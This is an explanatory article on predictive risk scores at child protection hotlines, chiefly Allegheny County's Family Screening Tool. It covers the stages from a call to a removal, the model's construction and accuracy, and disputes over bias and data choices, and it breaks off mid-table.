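# Predictive Risk Scores at Child Protection Hotlines and Their Distance from the Decision to Remove a Child

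## The stages from a hotline call to a child's removal

Child protection agencies are public bodies that receive reports of suspected abuse or neglect, investigate families and ask courts to place children in care. In the United States, states and counties run them under state law. Since 2016, some of these agencies have used predictive risk models at their hotlines. These statistical models use past records to estimate how likely a later event is, such as a child's placement in foster care. Hotline staff see the model's output as a risk score, usually from 1 (lowest) to 20 (highest), while deciding whether a report warrants investigation. The main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used since August 2016.

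Several decisions come between a hotline score and removal, which means taking a child from the parents' home into foster care or other state custody. Different people make these decisions, using different evidence and legal tests. Agencies remove about 2 percent of the children whom callers report. States set their own deadlines and definitions, but the steps follow much the same order across the country.

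### From the call to the hearing

The process begins with a referral, a report of suspected abuse or neglect to a child protection hotline. Professionals who know the child through their work made 70.9 percent of the referrals that agencies accepted, according to the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023* (2025), a yearly federal compilation of state figures. They were chiefly police and other legal staff (21.4 percent), school staff (21.1 percent) and medical staff (11.2 percent). Friends, neighbors and relatives made 14.8 percent. The rest came from anonymous callers and others whom the states did not classify.

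A call screener, working under a supervisor, then decides whether to screen the referral in for investigation or screen it out, which closes it without one. Agencies screen out referrals that do not concern abuse or neglect, that contain too little information to act on, or that belong to another agency or jurisdiction. The screener has the caller's account and whatever the records show. According to an April 2024 description by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, which runs the AFST, screeners check the caller's information against official data, add other members of the household, look up every name in the county's data warehouse and then generate the score. The intake office makes more than 80 decisions a day, which leaves little time for each family.

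Once a referral is screened in, a caseworker gathers evidence from the child, the family and others who know them. The investigation is meant to determine whether the child has been maltreated or is at risk of maltreatment, and what services the family needs. Some states instead assign less serious cases to an "alternative response", in which the agency assesses the family's needs but makes no finding about maltreatment. As Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026) explains, the agency does not remove a child in such a case unless it first transfers the case to an investigation.

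Investigators have weeks to reach a decision. Pennsylvania's statute on less serious referrals, as printed in Justia's *2023 Pennsylvania Consolidated & Unconsolidated Statutes* (2023), gives a county 60 days from receiving a referral to complete its assessment and decide whether to accept the family for services. In 2023, when counties were short of staff, the Pennsylvania Department of Human Services counted 661 abuse investigations that ran past 60 days. It counted 72 in 2025.

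At the end of an investigation, the agency makes a finding without a judge. If it substantiates at least one allegation, federal statistics count the child as a "victim". The standard of evidence varies by state. New York recently raised its standard from "some credible evidence" to "a fair preponderance of the evidence", meaning that maltreatment must be more likely than not. In fiscal 2024, agencies classified 15.8 percent of the children who received a response as victims and found the allegations unsubstantiated for 56.2 percent. Most of the others received an alternative response or were not the subject of an allegation, as happens when an agency looks at all the children in a household.

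The finding only loosely determines what happens next. The Children's Bureau reports that in 2023, 56.0 percent of victims and 19.9 percent of nonvictims received services after the child protection agency's response. Because there were far more nonvictims, they made up the majority of those served. Nonvictims also accounted for 40,076 of the children whom agencies removed and placed in foster care in connection with a referral that year, more than a quarter of the total. The finding concerns what has already happened to a child, while decisions about services and removal also depend on what caseworkers and courts expect to happen.

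When a Pennsylvania county agency accepts a family for services, it opens a case and writes a service plan. If a child at high risk remains in the home, a caseworker or contractor must see the child at least once a week. If the family refuses services that the agency considers in the child's best interest, the agency must go to court. An open case can therefore lead to a removal long after the hotline call that started it.

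The removal itself can be subject to prior approval, which an official must obtain before acting, or to retrospective review, which comes afterward. Pennsylvania's statute requires prior approval for county workers, who may not take custody of a child "without judicial authorization based on the merits of the situation". In an emergency removal, an official who believes that a child is in immediate danger takes the child before any court has ordered it, and a judge decides at the post-removal hearing whether the child stays in custody. That judge can end the separation but, unlike a judge who refuses prior approval, cannot prevent it.

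Neither kind of judicial check applies to the screening decision for referrals that the AFST scores. The county may investigate or dismiss these referrals at its own discretion.

### Pennsylvania's two classes of referral

That discretion exists because Pennsylvania divides referrals into two classes. Child Protective Services (CPS) referrals allege abuse as state law defines it, and the county must investigate every one. General Protective Services (GPS) referrals raise concerns outside that definition. The Annie E. Casey Foundation's *General Protective Services* includes homelessness, domestic violence, inadequate supervision, a caregiver's drug use or mental illness, and a family's inability to provide basic necessities among these concerns. Caregiver substance use was the most common type among the GPS referrals that counties accepted in 2024. Counties may screen out GPS referrals, so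 these are the referrals whose outcome a hotline score can change.

In 2024 Pennsylvania received 176,496 General Protective Services (GPS) referrals, more than four times the 41,070 Child Protective Services (CPS) referrals. Counties substantiated 11.6 percent of the CPS referrals.

Other states mostly treat neglect as a form of maltreatment, but Pennsylvania's GPS cases do not enter the national maltreatment data, which distorts comparisons. Neglect accounts for 65.4 percent of victims nationally, according to *The Nation's Children* (2026), a fact sheet from the Child Welfare League of America. In Pennsylvania the share is 15.9 percent, according to the Administration for Children and Families' *Pennsylvania [Context Data]*, and nearly all the state's other recorded victims suffered physical or sexual abuse.

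GPS cases probably account for many removals. Pennsylvania recorded 4,516 victims in fiscal 2024 and 6,484 entries to foster care, so at least 1,968 of the children who entered care that year were not among its recorded victims. Some of them will have entered because of their own behavior or for other reasons unrelated to abuse. But neglect is the most common circumstance in foster care entries nationally, and most neglect reports to Pennsylvania's hotline are GPS referrals.

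Definitions differ elsewhere too. Child Trends' *State-level Data for Understanding Child Welfare in the United States* (2026) reports that every state counts medical neglect as maltreatment, but only 38 count educational neglect. It also reports that the threshold for removal varies among states and sometimes within them. Vermont's hotline also takes calls about truancy and delinquency, which helps explain why its referral rate is 169.1 per 1,000 children while Hawaii's is 19.2. Maine's rate of confirmed victims is more than ten times New Jersey's. Child Welfare Monitor, a blog critical of recent efforts to scale back child protection, reasonably doubts that Maine has ten times as much maltreatment.

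### How many children reach each stage

The newest edition of the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment* series, published on January 16, 2026, covers federal fiscal year 2024 (October 2023 through September 2024). Counts of children entering foster care come from a separate federal data set, which the bureau publishes in *The AFCARS Dashboard*.

| Stage (United States) | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 |
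|---|---|---|
| Referrals (national estimate) | 4,399,000 | 4,365,000 |
| Share of referrals screened in | 47.5% | 47.1% |
| Children investigated or given an alternative response | 3,081,715 | about 3 million |
| Children found to be victims | 546,159 | 532,228 |
| Children entering foster care, for any reason | 175,060 | 172,600 |

The referral totals are estimates because a few jurisdictions, including Pennsylvania, do not report the referrals they screen out. CWLA gives a lower figure for 2024, 4,087,496, which appears to include only the referrals that states reported. The figure of about 3 million children for 2024 follows from the published rate of 40.6 per 1,000.

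The dashboard's preliminary count of foster care entries for fiscal 2025 is 175,008. Washington State's figures were first included in 2025, so the apparent rise over 2024 is not a trend. Neglect was a circumstance in 55 percent of the 2025 entries, a caretaker's drug use in 29 percent, physical abuse in 13 percent and inadequate housing in 10 percent. More than one circumstance can apply to a child. The child's own behavior was a circumstance in 8 percent, so not all foster care entries result from maltreatment referrals.

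In the data from the 2023 edition, removals that followed a referral amount to 1.9 percent of the children referred that year, or about one in 54. Agencies in 50 of the 52 reporting jurisdictions removed 105,153 victims and 40,076 nonvictims between the date of the referral and 90 days after the finding, for a total of 145,229 removals against 7,782,000 referred children. A child referred twice counts twice. Among children who received an investigation or alternative response, the share was about 3.9 percent. Even if every child who entered foster care in 2023 had arrived through a hotline call, the share of referred children would be 2.2 percent.

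These percentages describe what happens within a few months of one referral. The AFST predicts outcomes over two years, and the share of children removed in that time is higher because a child may be referred again and removed after the later call.

Agencies close more than half of all referrals at the first step, screening, and they have become stricter. Child Welfare Monitor calculates that the share of referrals screened in fell from 57.6 percent in 2017 to 47.1 percent in 2024. Some states with large declines attributed them to centralized hotlines, clearer criteria or new screening tools. Finkelhor and Saito (2026), in *Updated Trends in Child Maltreatment, 2024*, find the declines in confirmed cases encouraging and point out that overall reports to agencies have increased over the same period. Fewer confirmed cases could mean less maltreatment, but agencies that investigate a smaller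 share of referrals will also confirm fewer cases.

### Why Allegheny County wanted a model

Before the AFST, Allegheny's screeners worked without any assessment tool. Such tools were common elsewhere, and about two thirds of states use some version of Structured Decision Making, a set of forms with fixed questions that a worker answers about the family. Allegheny's screeners could open a family's past records in the county's systems, and the county required them to review the relevant ones before deciding. But the Allegheny County Department of Human Services concluded that screeners could not efficiently find, read and make sense of everything available, and that different screeners reached different decisions.

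As a result, the county says, nearly 50 percent of the lowest-risk referrals led to an investigation, while screeners closed a quarter of the highest-risk referrals without one. The county wanted a model that would reduce both unnecessary investigations and missed cases, and that would make screeners more consistent in how they used the data.

These figures call for caution because they come from a paper in which the agency that bought the model defends it, and "risk" there seems to mean risk as ranked by the model. A screener who investigated a family with a low score may have heard something alarming on the telephone that no record contained, so some decisions that look like errors by the model's ranking may have been sound. The inconsistency between screeners is harder to explain this way.

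Allegheny County began looking for a model in 2014, with support from the Richard King Mellon Foundation. According to the *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, by the county's Department of Human Services, the county ran a competitive procurement and chose a team from Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand, led by Rhema Vaithianathan and including Emily Putnam-Hornstein of the University of Southern California. The county commissioned separate evaluations of how staff used the tool and of its effects, as well as an ethical review by Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill. They judged the tool ethically appropriate, largely because it was more accurate than what it replaced. Screeners began using it in August 2016. The county says it was the first tool of its kind in child welfare decisions. Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties (Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas) have since introduced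 similar tools.

### Four measures of distance

The distance between a hotline score and a child's removal depends on how many decisions come between them, whether the later decision-makers see the score, how much time passes, and how much the legal question changes. These factors can vary separately.

After an Allegheny screener sends a GPS referral for investigation, a caseworker must assess the family, the agency must decide that the case warrants going to court, and a judge must authorize custody. Any of the three can stop the process. Several people therefore have a chance to notice if the screener wrongly screened a family in, but if the screener wrongly screens a family out, nobody at the agency looks again until someone makes another call.

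Seeing a risk score can sway an investigator who is supposed to be weighing fresh evidence. In Allegheny County, no caseworker, including the investigator, sees the score once the county has decided to investigate. The investigator does know that a screener thought the referral worth pursuing, so the score can still have an indirect influence through the screener's decision. If an agency showed investigators the score, it could influence the decision to remove a child much more directly, even if the sequence of decisions stayed the same.

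A child may be removed hours or years after the hotline call. A caseworker who finds a child in danger on the first visit may seek custody that day, when the agency knows little beyond the call and what the caseworker has just seen. If the removal comes a year into an open case, the agency has information from months of visits, and the records used to calculate the score are out of date.

The legal question also changes at each stage. A screener asks whether a referral falls within the agency's remit and warrants investigation. An investigator asks whether maltreatment occurred or is likely, and a judge asks whether the facts justify removing the child. The AFST blurs these stages somewhat because it predicts court-ordered removal within two years but informs the decision whether to investigate. A high score means that children with similar records have often been placed in foster care. It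 does not establish grounds for removing this child, and the referral has not yet been investigated when the screener reads the score.

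## How a screening score is calculated and what it predicts

An Allegheny screener enters the people involved in a referral into the county's case system, then generates the score with one click. The software uses the county's data warehouse to score every child in the household, including those the caller did not describe as victims. The warehouse links 21 data sources, including child protection files, jail bookings, and publicly funded mental health and drug treatment, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). The county also generates scores for CPS referrals, but screeners use them only for GPS referrals, according to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026).

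The matching software sometimes fails to link all the identity numbers that belong to one person, and the score then leaves out any records the county holds under a missed number. When the county has only basic details, such as age and address, for everyone in the referral, it does not use a score.

### From records to a number

The model's inputs, called features, are recorded facts expressed as numbers. One feature is 1 if the alleged perpetrator has ever been in the county jail and 0 otherwise. Another is the number of referrals about the child in the past 90 days. When a record is missing, the software enters 0, often with an extra feature to mark the gap.

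To build the first version, the developers used 76,964 records from April 2010 to July 2014, with more than 800 variables for each. Each record represents one child in one referral, and there were 36,840 separate referrals, as Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) explain in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening decisions*. The county has mistakenly described the records as nearly 77,000 referrals. The developers used the 46,503 records in which the county had investigated, training the model on about 70 percent of them and testing its predictions on the rest.

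Training means choosing a weight for each feature. The AFST uses logistic regression, which adds up the weighted features and converts the total into a probability:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here p is the predicted probability that the child will enter foster care within two years, each x is a feature, each b is that feature's weight, and b₀ is a starting value common to all children. Suppose a child's features add up to z = −2, which gives a probability of 12 percent. One more feature with a weight of 0.5 would raise z to −1.5 and the probability to 18 percent. The weights in this example are invented, but the county supplies the real ones on request.

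With hundreds of features, ordinary logistic regression picks up chance patterns in the training records that do not recur in new ones. Since Version 2, introduced in December 2018, the developers have dealt with this by using a method called LASSO. It chooses the weights that make the following sum as small as possible:

−(1/n) Σ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ] + λ ( |b₁| + |b₂| + … + |bₖ| )

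The first part measures error. For each of the n children in the training records, y is 1 if the child entered foster care within two years and 0 if not. For a child who did, a prediction of 0.9 contributes about 0.1 before averaging and a prediction of 0.1 contributes about 2.3, so confident mistakes add the most error. The second part is the penalty, which is the sum of the sizes of all the weights, multiplied by λ. The penalty grows by λ for each unit of weight, even when the weight is very small, so a feature keeps a weight only if it reduces the error by more than that. All other features get a weight of exactly zero and drop out of the model.

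A larger λ leaves fewer features. To choose λ, the developers divided the training records into ten parts, fitted the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on each part. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that the procedure kept 126 of 451 candidate features. The developers also tried methods that combine hundreds of decision trees. These predicted about as well, but a list of weights was easier to install and to check for faults.

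The remaining weights describe correlations. If two features carry much the same information, the procedure may keep one and discard the other. Keeping or discarding a feature does not show whether the fact it records puts a child in danger.

Screeners see a score from 1 to 20, not the predicted probability itself. To set the scores, the developers ranked the predictions for past records and divided them into 20 bands with equal numbers of records, so a score of 20 means that the child's predicted probability falls within the top 5 percent of those predictions. The bands cover a narrow range of probabilities where many children have similar predictions and a wide range at the top, where predictions spread out. Two children who both score 19 can therefore differ more in predicted risk than a child who scores 6 and another who scores 10. Chouldechova and colleagues, who include the tool's developers,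 concede that the choice of 20 bands "was not a principled decision".

Finally, the software gives the whole referral the highest score of any child in the household. If one child scores 12 and another 16, the screener sees 16. For the highest and lowest scores, depending on the children's ages, the screener sees a label and a default decision instead of a number. Using the household maximum makes high scores more common among referrals than among children's records. Scores of 18 to 20 are defined to cover 15 percent of children's records, but when the county introduced Version 2, it classed 24 percent of referrals as high-risk, even though that label also required a child of 16 or younger.

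### What changed between versions

Version 1, in use from August 2016 to November 2018, consisted of two models. One predicted whether a child would be removed within two years if the county investigated, and the other predicted whether the child would be referred again within two years if the county closed the current referral. The screener saw the higher of the two scores, so a high score could mean that the child was likely either to enter foster care or to be referred again.

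The developers dropped the re-referral model in Version 2. Repeated calls can come from a custody dispute, and screeners did not find that calls with high re-referral scores were the ones that needed investigating. Black children were more overrepresented in referrals than at any later stage, so predicting referrals carried that imbalance into the score. When the developers compared scores with hospital records of injuries, the re-referral model added nothing to the removal model. Pennsylvania had also widened the duty to report suspected abuse at the end of 2014, after the period covered by the training referrals, so old patterns of re-referral were a poor guide to new ones.

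Version 2 also added birth records. It dropped records of public benefits, such as food assistance and cash aid, and most of its mental health features, because the source systems had changed and the new data no longer matched the old. The developers said at the time that they were working to restore the mental health features.

Version 1 used the family's history but not the current allegation, although the screener had the caller's account. The developers thought this omission might have made the score less credible to staff, who relied heavily on the allegation. Version 2 added the allegation as a set of categories. The published list includes 14, such as caregiver substance abuse, inadequate housing, truancy and physical maltreatment. The model records each one only as present or absent, so the caller's description of what happened still does not enter the calculation.

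Version 3 is the latest version that the county or its critics name, so it is the best available answer to what screeners use now. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes it as the version then in use, but the county's current web page gives no version number. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services labels scores from July 2019 to December 2020 as Version 3, whereas the ACLU received the weights in use in July 2021 and calls them Version 2.1, a revision of Version 2. The county and the ACLU may number the versions differently. Version 3 again includes mental health diagnoses, according to the ACLU. It is unclear whether Version 3 still uses the allegation categories.

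Many of the same developers built the Colorado model, which researchers have tested in a randomized trial. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes it as a LASSO model trained on about 500,000 records from several Colorado counties. The model draws mainly on past child welfare involvement and excludes race, ethnicity and disability. It does not use the current allegation, because the state's servers do not hold the text of incoming referrals.

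| | AFST Version 1 | AFST Version 2 | Colorado trial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use | August 2016 to November 2018 | From December 2018 | Trial from November 2020 to March 2022 |
| Child-referral records | 76,964 | 82,211 | About 500,000 |
| Period of referrals | 2010–2014 | 2010–2014 | 2010–2014 |
| Method | Logistic regression | LASSO | LASSO |
| Features with a weight | 71 in the removal model | 126 | Not disclosed |
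| Outcome predicted | Removal; re-referral | Removal | Removal |
| Current allegation | Not used | Used, by category | Not used |

### How well scores predict removal

The Colorado software displayed the predicted probability of removal in a corner of the screen. The probability was less than 0.5 percent for a child with a score of 1, 14 percent for a score of 15, and 48 percent for a score of 20. Most of the rise comes in the last few steps, so a reader who takes 15 out of 20 to mean a 75 percent risk will overestimate the risk about fivefold. Even at the top score, the model predicted that slightly more than half of the children would not enter foster care within two years. The trial teams knew that the relationship between score and probability was uneven, but in practice they appear to have discussed only the score.

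Such percentages are useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that predicted and actual rates agree. If it predicts a 48 percent chance of removal for a large group of children, about 48 in every 100 of them are later removed. In the test records that Allegheny's developers published rates for, courts placed around 55 percent of the investigated children who scored 20 under Version 2 outside the home. The rate for all investigated children in the county's earlier data was 13 percent. Children with the top score were therefore much more likely than average to be removed, but a forecast that each of them would be removed would have been wrong for nearly half.

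A model can be calibrated overall and still mean different things for different groups. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore require that children with the same score have the same rate of removal whatever their race:

P(removed | score, race) = P(removed | score)

In a reconstruction of Version 1, Black and White children with the same score at the top of the scale had different removal rates. Among children who scored 20, the maximum, courts removed 50 percent of Black children and 30 percent of White children. A White child who scored 20 had about the same chance of removal as a Black child who scored 18. The gap was smaller in Version 2, but its developers still found that non-Black children received somewhat higher scores than their removal rates warranted.

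Researchers usually summarize predictive accuracy with the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen child whom a court removed had a higher score than a randomly chosen child whom no court removed, with ties counted as half. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The Colorado model's AUC of 0.76 means that it ranks about 76 of every 100 such pairs correctly.

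Grimon and Mills compare Colorado's AUC with 0.72 for Allegheny, a figure from an internal county report of 2019, and attribute Colorado's advantage to its larger training set. That advantage may not exist, because the county's published report on Version 2, also from 2019, gives an AUC of 0.76, with 0.74 for Black children and 0.77 for non-Black children. Logistic regression without the penalty reached only 0.64 on the same data.

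The developers first reported an AUC of 0.77 to 0.78 for Version 1, then found two mistakes that had made it too high. They had allowed siblings from the same referral to be split between the training and test records, and because siblings tend to have the same outcome, the test partly measured what the model had memorized. The developers had also selected the features using all the records, including the test records. A corrected test of a copy of the model gave an AUC of 0.74. The mistakes affected the estimate of accuracy but not the scores that screeners saw.

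The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every predicted probability would ruin the calibration without changing the AUC. The AUC also does not show how a model performs at the cutoffs that trigger a default. Figures for the high-risk label are more relevant to that. The developers' report on Version 2 gives two slightly different results for the share of referrals that would have carried the label and led to the placement of at least one child within two years, between 43 and 48 percent of those labeled. These referrals made up about 54 percent of all referrals that ended in a placement.

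### Removal as a stand-in for harm

In its FAQ, the county compares the newer model favorably with digital mammography in women without symptoms. The comparison leaves out a difference in how accuracy is judged, since doctors can check a mammogram against a biopsy, whereas the developers checked the AFST against a decision by the agency and a court.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services has given two descriptions of what the score predicts. On its current web page, it says the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". In its 2024 research summary, it refers instead to safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal. The second description is accurate, because the outcome in the training data was court-ordered removal, not harm. A child whose abuse nobody discovers is therefore counted in that data as a good outcome.

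The developers chose to predict removal because the county records it reliably and it usually indicates serious concern. Screeners also do not decide on removals, which makes it harder for them to bring about the outcome that the model predicts. The county adds that removal is "reasonably independent" of the agency because a judge decides and parents, children and the county all have lawyers. This argument is only partly convincing, since the judge rules on cases that the agency brings, largely on evidence that its caseworkers have gathered. Re-referral is arguably more independent, because calls come from outside the agency, but the model that predicted it was a worse guide to danger.

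Removal is an imperfect measure of harm, because some harmed children are not removed and some removals reflect other things. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) point out that an agency can often reduce the risk to a child without separating the family, so a child may need attention now but have a low probability of removal. If screeners investigated only the families likely to lose their children, they would miss those the agency could most easily help, and families would have more reason to see the agency as an adversary. In the records of a hotline that used such a model, the researchers found cases that screeners consistently treated as high-risk but that a model trained on removals did not rate as high-risk. They propose training models on screeners' decisions where those decisions are consistent, and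 on outcomes in other cases. They acknowledge that this method has a weakness, which is that screeners may agree because they share a prejudice.

If agencies or courts remove children in some groups more readily than children in others for similar conduct, a model trained on removals will reproduce that disparity. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research from Michigan in which calls about Black children were 55 percent more likely to end in foster care than calls about White children with the same potential for future maltreatment. A score can then be perfectly calibrated to removal and still overstate the danger to Black children.

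Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a thought experiment for separating this kind of problem from ordinary inaccuracy. They imagine an oracle that knows for certain which children will enter foster care, and ask which objections to the tool would remain. Critics could no longer complain about wrong predictions, but they could still object that foster care is a poor measure of maltreatment and that knowing a removal is coming does not show how to prevent it.

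Medical records provide the best evidence that scores capture more than the agency's habits. The developers linked the county's referrals to records from UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which treats most of the county's children. After a referral that Version 2 would have labeled high-risk, the odds of a hospital visit for an injury were 1.73 times those after other referrals. The ratio was 1.46 for injuries classed as abusive and 1.71 for suicide-related visits. Scores also rose with the likelihood of a later death or near-death that required a review under state law. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills used records that the developers did not have and found that higher scores went with more hospital visits of kinds associated with maltreatment.

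The developers used cancer as a check, reasoning that a score for abuse should not predict it. For all children combined, the ratio was 1.23, which could be due to chance, and they concluded that the model identified only abuse-related injuries. But for non-Black children the ratio for cancer was 1.68, which is unlikely to be due to chance and is higher than their ratio of 1.60 for abusive injury. The score evidently also reflects something about children's health or hospital use other than abuse. The medical evidence supports the claim that high-scoring children are worse off on average, but it gives weaker support to the claim that the score measures maltreatment.

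### The outcomes that nobody observed

Courts rarely consider removing a child after a referral that the county closes. The developers could therefore observe the outcome they wanted to predict only for children whom earlier screeners had chosen to investigate, and they left out the other 30,461 records, about 40 percent of the first data set. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem because past decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, or label. It matters because the hotline uses the model on every GPS referral, including the kinds that screeners used to close.

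Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 children have identical records, and screeners investigate only the 100 whose callers describe something alarming. Courts remove 30 of those 100, and would have removed 10 of the others if the county had investigated them too. The true rate for children with these records is 40 in 200, or 20 percent, but a model trained on the investigated children would estimate 30 percent. It would overstate the next such child's risk by half, because it predicts from records alone and the children it was trained on also had alarming calls.

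The allegation categories in Version 2 should reduce this error because they give the model some of the information the screeners had. They cannot eliminate it, because two calls in the same category may differ greatly in how alarming they are. In the developers' preliminary analyses, the models continued to perform well for children whose referrals the county closed but who were soon referred again and then investigated. These children are unlikely to represent all closed referrals, though, since a second call is itself a sign of trouble.

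A second difficulty would remain even if developers knew every child's outcome. A visit by a social worker may change what happens to a child, so the recorded outcome reflects both the child's situation and the agency's response. Coston and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2020), argue that developers should instead estimate and test counterfactual risk, which is the probability of an outcome if the screener were to make a specified decision, whatever the screener actually did.

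Consider two invented groups of 100 children, and take serious injury as the outcome.

| | Injured if the county closes the referral | Injured if it investigates | Injuries that investigation prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Group B | 12 | 10 | 2 |

If the county has always investigated both groups, its records contain only the outcomes in the middle column. A model trained on them will rate Group B at twice the risk of Group A. Group A will look safe because investigations protected it, and a screener who followed the ranking would give priority to the children whom an investigation helps least.

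The AFST predicts whether a child will be removed if the county investigates. That prediction is well defined, but the screener also needs to know what will happen to the child if the county does not investigate. The county can estimate this from injuries and deaths, if it has records of them, but not from removals, because a closed referral seldom leads to one.

Statistical methods can estimate what would have happened to a child under the other screening decision by comparing similar children whose referrals screeners handled differently. These methods depend on the data containing everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. At a hotline, much of that influence comes from what the caller said. The methods also need both investigated and closed cases for each type of referral. If screeners always close a certain type, there are no investigated cases of that type to learn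 from.

### How an investigation can raise the next score

Many of the features in Version 2 come from the agency's own earlier work. They include counts of referrals and confirmed allegations over the past 90 days or the past year, how many times the agency opened a case involving the child or a parent in the past 18 months, and recent foster care placements. The Colorado model's developers report that most of its predictive power comes from the family's past involvement with the child protection system.

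Suppose neighbors call about two families in the same circumstances. The screener sends the first referral for investigation and closes the second, perhaps because the office is busy that day. The investigator opens a case for the first family and arranges services. When the neighbors call again a year later, both families have a previous referral, but only the first has a previous case. If previous cases carry a positive weight, the first family gets a higher score, although the families differ only in what the agency did.

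Past involvement may still deserve some weight, because the agency presumably opened the case after the investigator found a need, and nobody looked for one in the second family. The distortion is greatest when the original decision was arbitrary or biased, because its effects remain in the record. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that if a group has faced more investigations than its circumstances warranted, a model that counts investigations will flag the same group again.

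The county counts earlier allegations whether or not an investigator confirmed them, but only while they remain in its system. Pennsylvania deletes an unfounded report after one year and 120 days. Confirmed reports can remain for five years and 120 days after the report or the end of services, or until the child reaches 23.

A separate feedback loop can form when developers retrain a model. If high scores lead to more investigations, and some of those end in removal, the removals are added to the data as evidence that the scores were right. Version 2 avoided this because the developers stopped recording outcomes on July 31, 2016, just before screeners began using the tool. Any version trained on data from later years could be affected by the loop.

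### Criticism of the design

In the ACLU's audit, Gerchick and colleagues argue that many of these technical choices are policy decisions. They obtained training data and model weights from the county, rebuilt the model with different choices and compared the results. They criticized the household maximum, features connected with disability and the justice system, and features that a family can never change.

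The audit illustrates the household maximum with three children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose scores are 5, 10 and 18. The call concerns the youngest, who has the lowest score, but the screener sees a high-risk label for the family because of the oldest child's score. In the test data, this way of combining scores labeled 33 percent of Black households high-risk, compared with 20 percent of other households. Household size does not explain the gap, because Black families received higher scores on average than other families with the same number of children.

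The county has a reasonable argument for considering everyone, since its staff had to assess all the children in a referral long before the AFST existed, but it could do that without giving the whole referral a single score. Colorado's software listed a score for each child, although it displayed the highest one most prominently. The AFST's developers tested it mainly on individual children, while screeners use it on households. When the ACLU tested it on households, in some cases accuracy was lower and racial differences were greater.

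The features linked to disability come from public mental health service records. Version 2.1 had three such features, including whether the alleged perpetrator had ever used these services. The audit found pairs of people who were identical on every feature except this one, and the person with the history scored up to three points higher. Families who pay for private treatment do not appear in these records, so the feature reflects reliance on public services as well as mental health. A parent who seeks help from the county can therefore raise a child's score.

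The models also use features related to poverty. Version 1 used records of eligibility for public benefits, which covered 97 percent of referred Black households and 80 percent of other referred households. Version 2 dropped these records, but its feature list still included the mother's education, a local poverty rate, and whether Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, had paid for the child's birth. The county does not use race because it found that race did not improve accuracy, but it acknowledges that other features, such as criminal history, are correlated with race.

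Some features record whether a person has ever been in the county jail or on juvenile probation, no matter how long ago. The jail feature counts even stays that did not lead to a conviction, and it applied to 65 percent of referred Black households and 40 percent of other referred households. The juvenile probation feature applied to 27 percent and 9 percent, respectively. A parent cannot remove such a mark, which, according to the audit, keeps a family under suspicion permanently.

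The audit found that these features add little to the model's accuracy. Its rebuilt model had an AUC of 0.739. Removing either the juvenile probation data or the features recording whether a person had ever been in a given system lowered the AUC to 0.737. Removing all the disputed groups together, including mental health, lowered it by less than 0.01. Every feature may still have predictive power, as the county argues, because other features may carry the same information. But if so, predictive power alone is a weak reason to include a feature that burdens people with disabilities or old convictions.

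Leaving out the probation data barely changed the AUC, but it reduced by more than 10 percent the share of families with a probation history who received the high-risk label. Two models can therefore rank children equally well on average and still select different families. The Colorado model supports the critics on the choice of data, since it excludes disability and performs about as well as Version 2, although it was trained on far more records.

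The ACLU asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none when it published. The county's fullest reply on disability appeared in *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare could have the potential for discrimination* (Ho and Burke, 2023), which reported on complaints to the Justice Department about the tool's treatment of parents with disabilities. The county said that the disability data "is predictive of the outcomes" and that such parents may need additional support. It also said that other risk assessments use similar information and that it had sometimes removed disability-related data when updating the model. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, the lead developers, deferred to the county on how the algorithm works. In an earlier Associated Press story carried by KTVZ, they had defended their work as transparent, saying that they publish the fields and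 methods behind each model in full use.

The county's point about support would be more convincing if staff used the score to offer help rather than to decide whom to investigate. The developers have a stronger answer on race. Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom built the tool, argue that the AFST should be compared with screeners working unaided, and they find that racial gaps narrowed after it was introduced. That finding is evidence about whether the county was better off with the tool than without it. The ACLU instead compared the AFST with a version that lacked the disputed features, which the developers' study does not test.

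## What screeners and supervisors do with the score

Two people handle each GPS referral at the Allegheny hotline. A screener takes the call, looks up the family and recommends what to do, which takes 25 to 35 minutes on average. A supervisor then reads the report, including the risk score, and makes the final decision. The supervisor can close the referral, send it for investigation or request a field screen, in which a caseworker makes a preliminary visit to find out whether the family needs investigating. Supervisors may request a field screen when information is missing or a child is under four.

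Published accounts differ on when the screener sees the score. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), based on observations of and interviews with nine screeners and four supervisors in July 2021, reports that the screener makes a recommendation and then runs the tool. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that the screener receives the score first, weighs it with everything else and then makes a recommendation. The order could matter because seeing the score first may affect how a screener reads the rest of the file, whereas a screener who has already formed an opinion can check the score against it.

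### What appears on the screen

Under the display rules that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services described in April 2024, the screener sees a number for some referrals and a label for others. Each label comes with a default decision that the software has already selected.

| Household score | Ages of the children | What the screener sees | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
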